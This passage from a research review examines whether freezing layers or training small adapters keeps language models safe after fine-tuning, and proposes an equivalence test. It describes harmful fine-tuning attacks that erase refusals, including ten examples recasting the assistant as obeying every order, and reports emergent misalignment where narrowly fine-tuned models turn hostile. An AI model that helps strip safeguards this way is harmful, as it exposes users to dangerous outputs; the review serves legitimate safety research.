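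In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, further training the models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After training on 100 such examples, the four models with frozen safety layers refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, down from over 92%. Results were not clearly worse when the same number of layers was frozen elsewhere.

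To find a better place to freeze, they also ran the original and damaged versions of a model side by side and, at every step of the answer, replaced the damaged model's vectors at one layer with the original's. Refusals returned abruptly once the replacement was deep enough, which in Llama-3.1-8B was at layer 15, counting from zero. They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the harmful training. Refusals still fell to between 0% and 1%, and restoring them now required replacing the vectors at layer 27 or 28. Five other models, each frozen up to its own measured depth, lost their refusals in the same way.

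This is compensation again, but here the unfrozen layers learned the harmful behaviour that the frozen ones could not.

Freezing did help when there were few harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B it preserved refusals after 10 examples but not after 25. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, the frozen model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, but when 15% was harmful, it refused 8% to 14%. This fits an earlier result from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast the assistant as one that obeys every order. Harmful requests then succeeded 99.8% of the time with no layers frozen, 79.6% with three early layers frozen and 1.2% with six. Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution against a few bad examples in a customer's data, but an attacker can defeat it by adding more.

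Lee and colleagues scored refusal and harmfulness separately, and the two scores often diverged. Freezing up to the measured depth hardly raised the refusal rate after 100 harmful examples, yet a safety classifier rated the frozen models' answers less harmful on all six models. The share of answers that were safe without being refusals rose from 7% to 30%, and about two thirds of those included a legal or ethical warning. Both scores were needed to detect the collapse in refusals and the reduction in harmfulness.

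The bands may not be reproducible. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) could not identify a safety band in any of the four original models. They also tested methods that pick out individual weights or neurons, using ten sets of harmful prompts for each method. When one method selected the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 29% of the weights chosen with at least one set were chosen with all ten. Excluding weights that also mattered for ordinary requests cut this to 18%.

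Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. Their figures also show that the methods find something real, because ten random selections of 1% would share practically no weights. But if a defence froze only the region found with one set of prompts, many of the weights found with another set could still change. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which freezing safety-critical weights failed to keep a model safe.

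The layers where safety is most vulnerable also vary between models. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning changed the vectors for harmful prompts, relative to those for harmless prompts. The ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of a 3-billion-weight model and layers 15 to 19 of a 7-billion-weight one.

### Safety when the original weights stay frozen

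A stricter approach freezes every original weight and trains only small additions. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) compared four such methods on harmless conversation data. Two were LoRA and IA³, which learns numbers that rescale signals inside the layers. The other two, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, learn extra vectors placed in front of the user's prompt.

In one study, researchers tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in several ways and analysed 235 of the resulting models. LoRA and IA³ usually preserved or slightly improved safety. The two prompt methods more often reduced it, and P-Tuning did so in all 11 categories of harm tested. A model's behaviour can therefore change even when its original weights do not, because new input vectors can change the frozen layers' output.

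Taraghi and colleagues did not compare layers at different depths, so their results don't show whether early, middle or late layers are safest to train. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) did compare depths, using a method that restricts safety training to directions associated with safe and unsafe behaviour. In a 26-layer model, training layer 15 or 20 alone worked better than training layer 5 or 10 alone. Training all four together gave 96.8% safe answers, compared with 92.4% for training all 26.

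The average safety score in Taraghi and colleagues' experiments fell by only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant, but some categories changed more. Child abuse and adult content, which were among the safest categories before tuning, had the largest average drops. Each category has only 30 prompts, so a single changed answer moves its score by 3.3 points. The pattern across many models is therefore more reliable than any one model's result.

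Safety scores were also a poor guide to fairness. Taraghi and colleagues used questions that invite a stereotyped answer, such as asking whether a boy or a girl is bad at maths. When the context doesn't settle the matter, the correct answer is "unknown". Llama's safety score was the most stable of the four, but its accuracy on these ambiguous questions fell by 30 points or more in a quarter of its tuned versions. DPO did less damage to fairness than SFT, but neither had a consistent advantage on safety.

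These figures may understate the worst cases. Taraghi and colleagues excluded 29 tuned models that crashed during testing or lost too much conversational ability, and they scored safety and conversation only on single-turn prompts.

### Small changes with wide effects

Training a small part of a model can also change its answers to prompts unrelated to the training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated open-ended questions, up to 40% of the time when LoRA covered all the layers. With a single rank-1 adapter in one layer, a 48-layer model gave such answers roughly 10% to 20% of the time, and almost all of its answers were still coherent.

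Freezing 47 of the 48 layers limited where the weights could change, but not which topics the change affected. A test of medical knowledge or general conversation could easily have missed this.

### What an equivalence test would compare

A proper test would compare the partially trained model directly with a fully tuned one. It would first measure how much two fully tuned models with different random seeds differ, since even they won't agree on every question. If the partially trained model differs from a fully tuned one by no more than that, there is little reason to treat it as a different model.

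The simplest comparison is answer by answer. Alongside the two scores, researchers would report $b + c$, the share of questions that only one of the models got right. They would also have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as equal. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough to show that the scores are equal, because a small test can miss large differences too. Suppose two models truly have the same accuracy but $b + c$ is 20%. An experimenter would need about 4,300 questions to have an 80% chance of showing, with the usual 5% error rate, that their scores are within 2 points of each other. That is more than three times the size of GSM8K's test set.

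Answers can differ in ways that neither score nor agreement captures, so the test should also compare the probabilities the models give to each next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens written by the fully tuned model, the average divergence per token is

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{full}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{full}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{partial}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

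where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. $D$ is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities at every step. Rajani and colleagues used KL divergence to track how far GRPO and SFT moved the model from its starting point, and found that SFT moved it further and much earlier in training. That measures distance from the base model, though, and two models can be equally far from it while differing greatly from each other. The comparison should also use answers written by the partial model, since those may contain text that the full model would almost never produce.

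For safety, the test needs at least three separate scores: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how harmful its answers are when it doesn't refuse, and how often it refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first two. Results for each category of harm would show losses that an average hides. Another check is to fine-tune both models on 5, 10, 25 and 100 harmful examples, because two models that refuse equally often may not be equally hard to corrupt.

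Multi-turn conversations need their own scores, as the added-layer experiment showed. The prompts should include topics far from the training data, where Turner and colleagues found the misbehaviour. To measure retained knowledge, evaluators should run both models and the base model on the same tests, with separate scores for facts, arithmetic and instruction following. If the partial model forgets less than the full one, the two aren't equivalent, but the difference is a reason to prefer the partial model.
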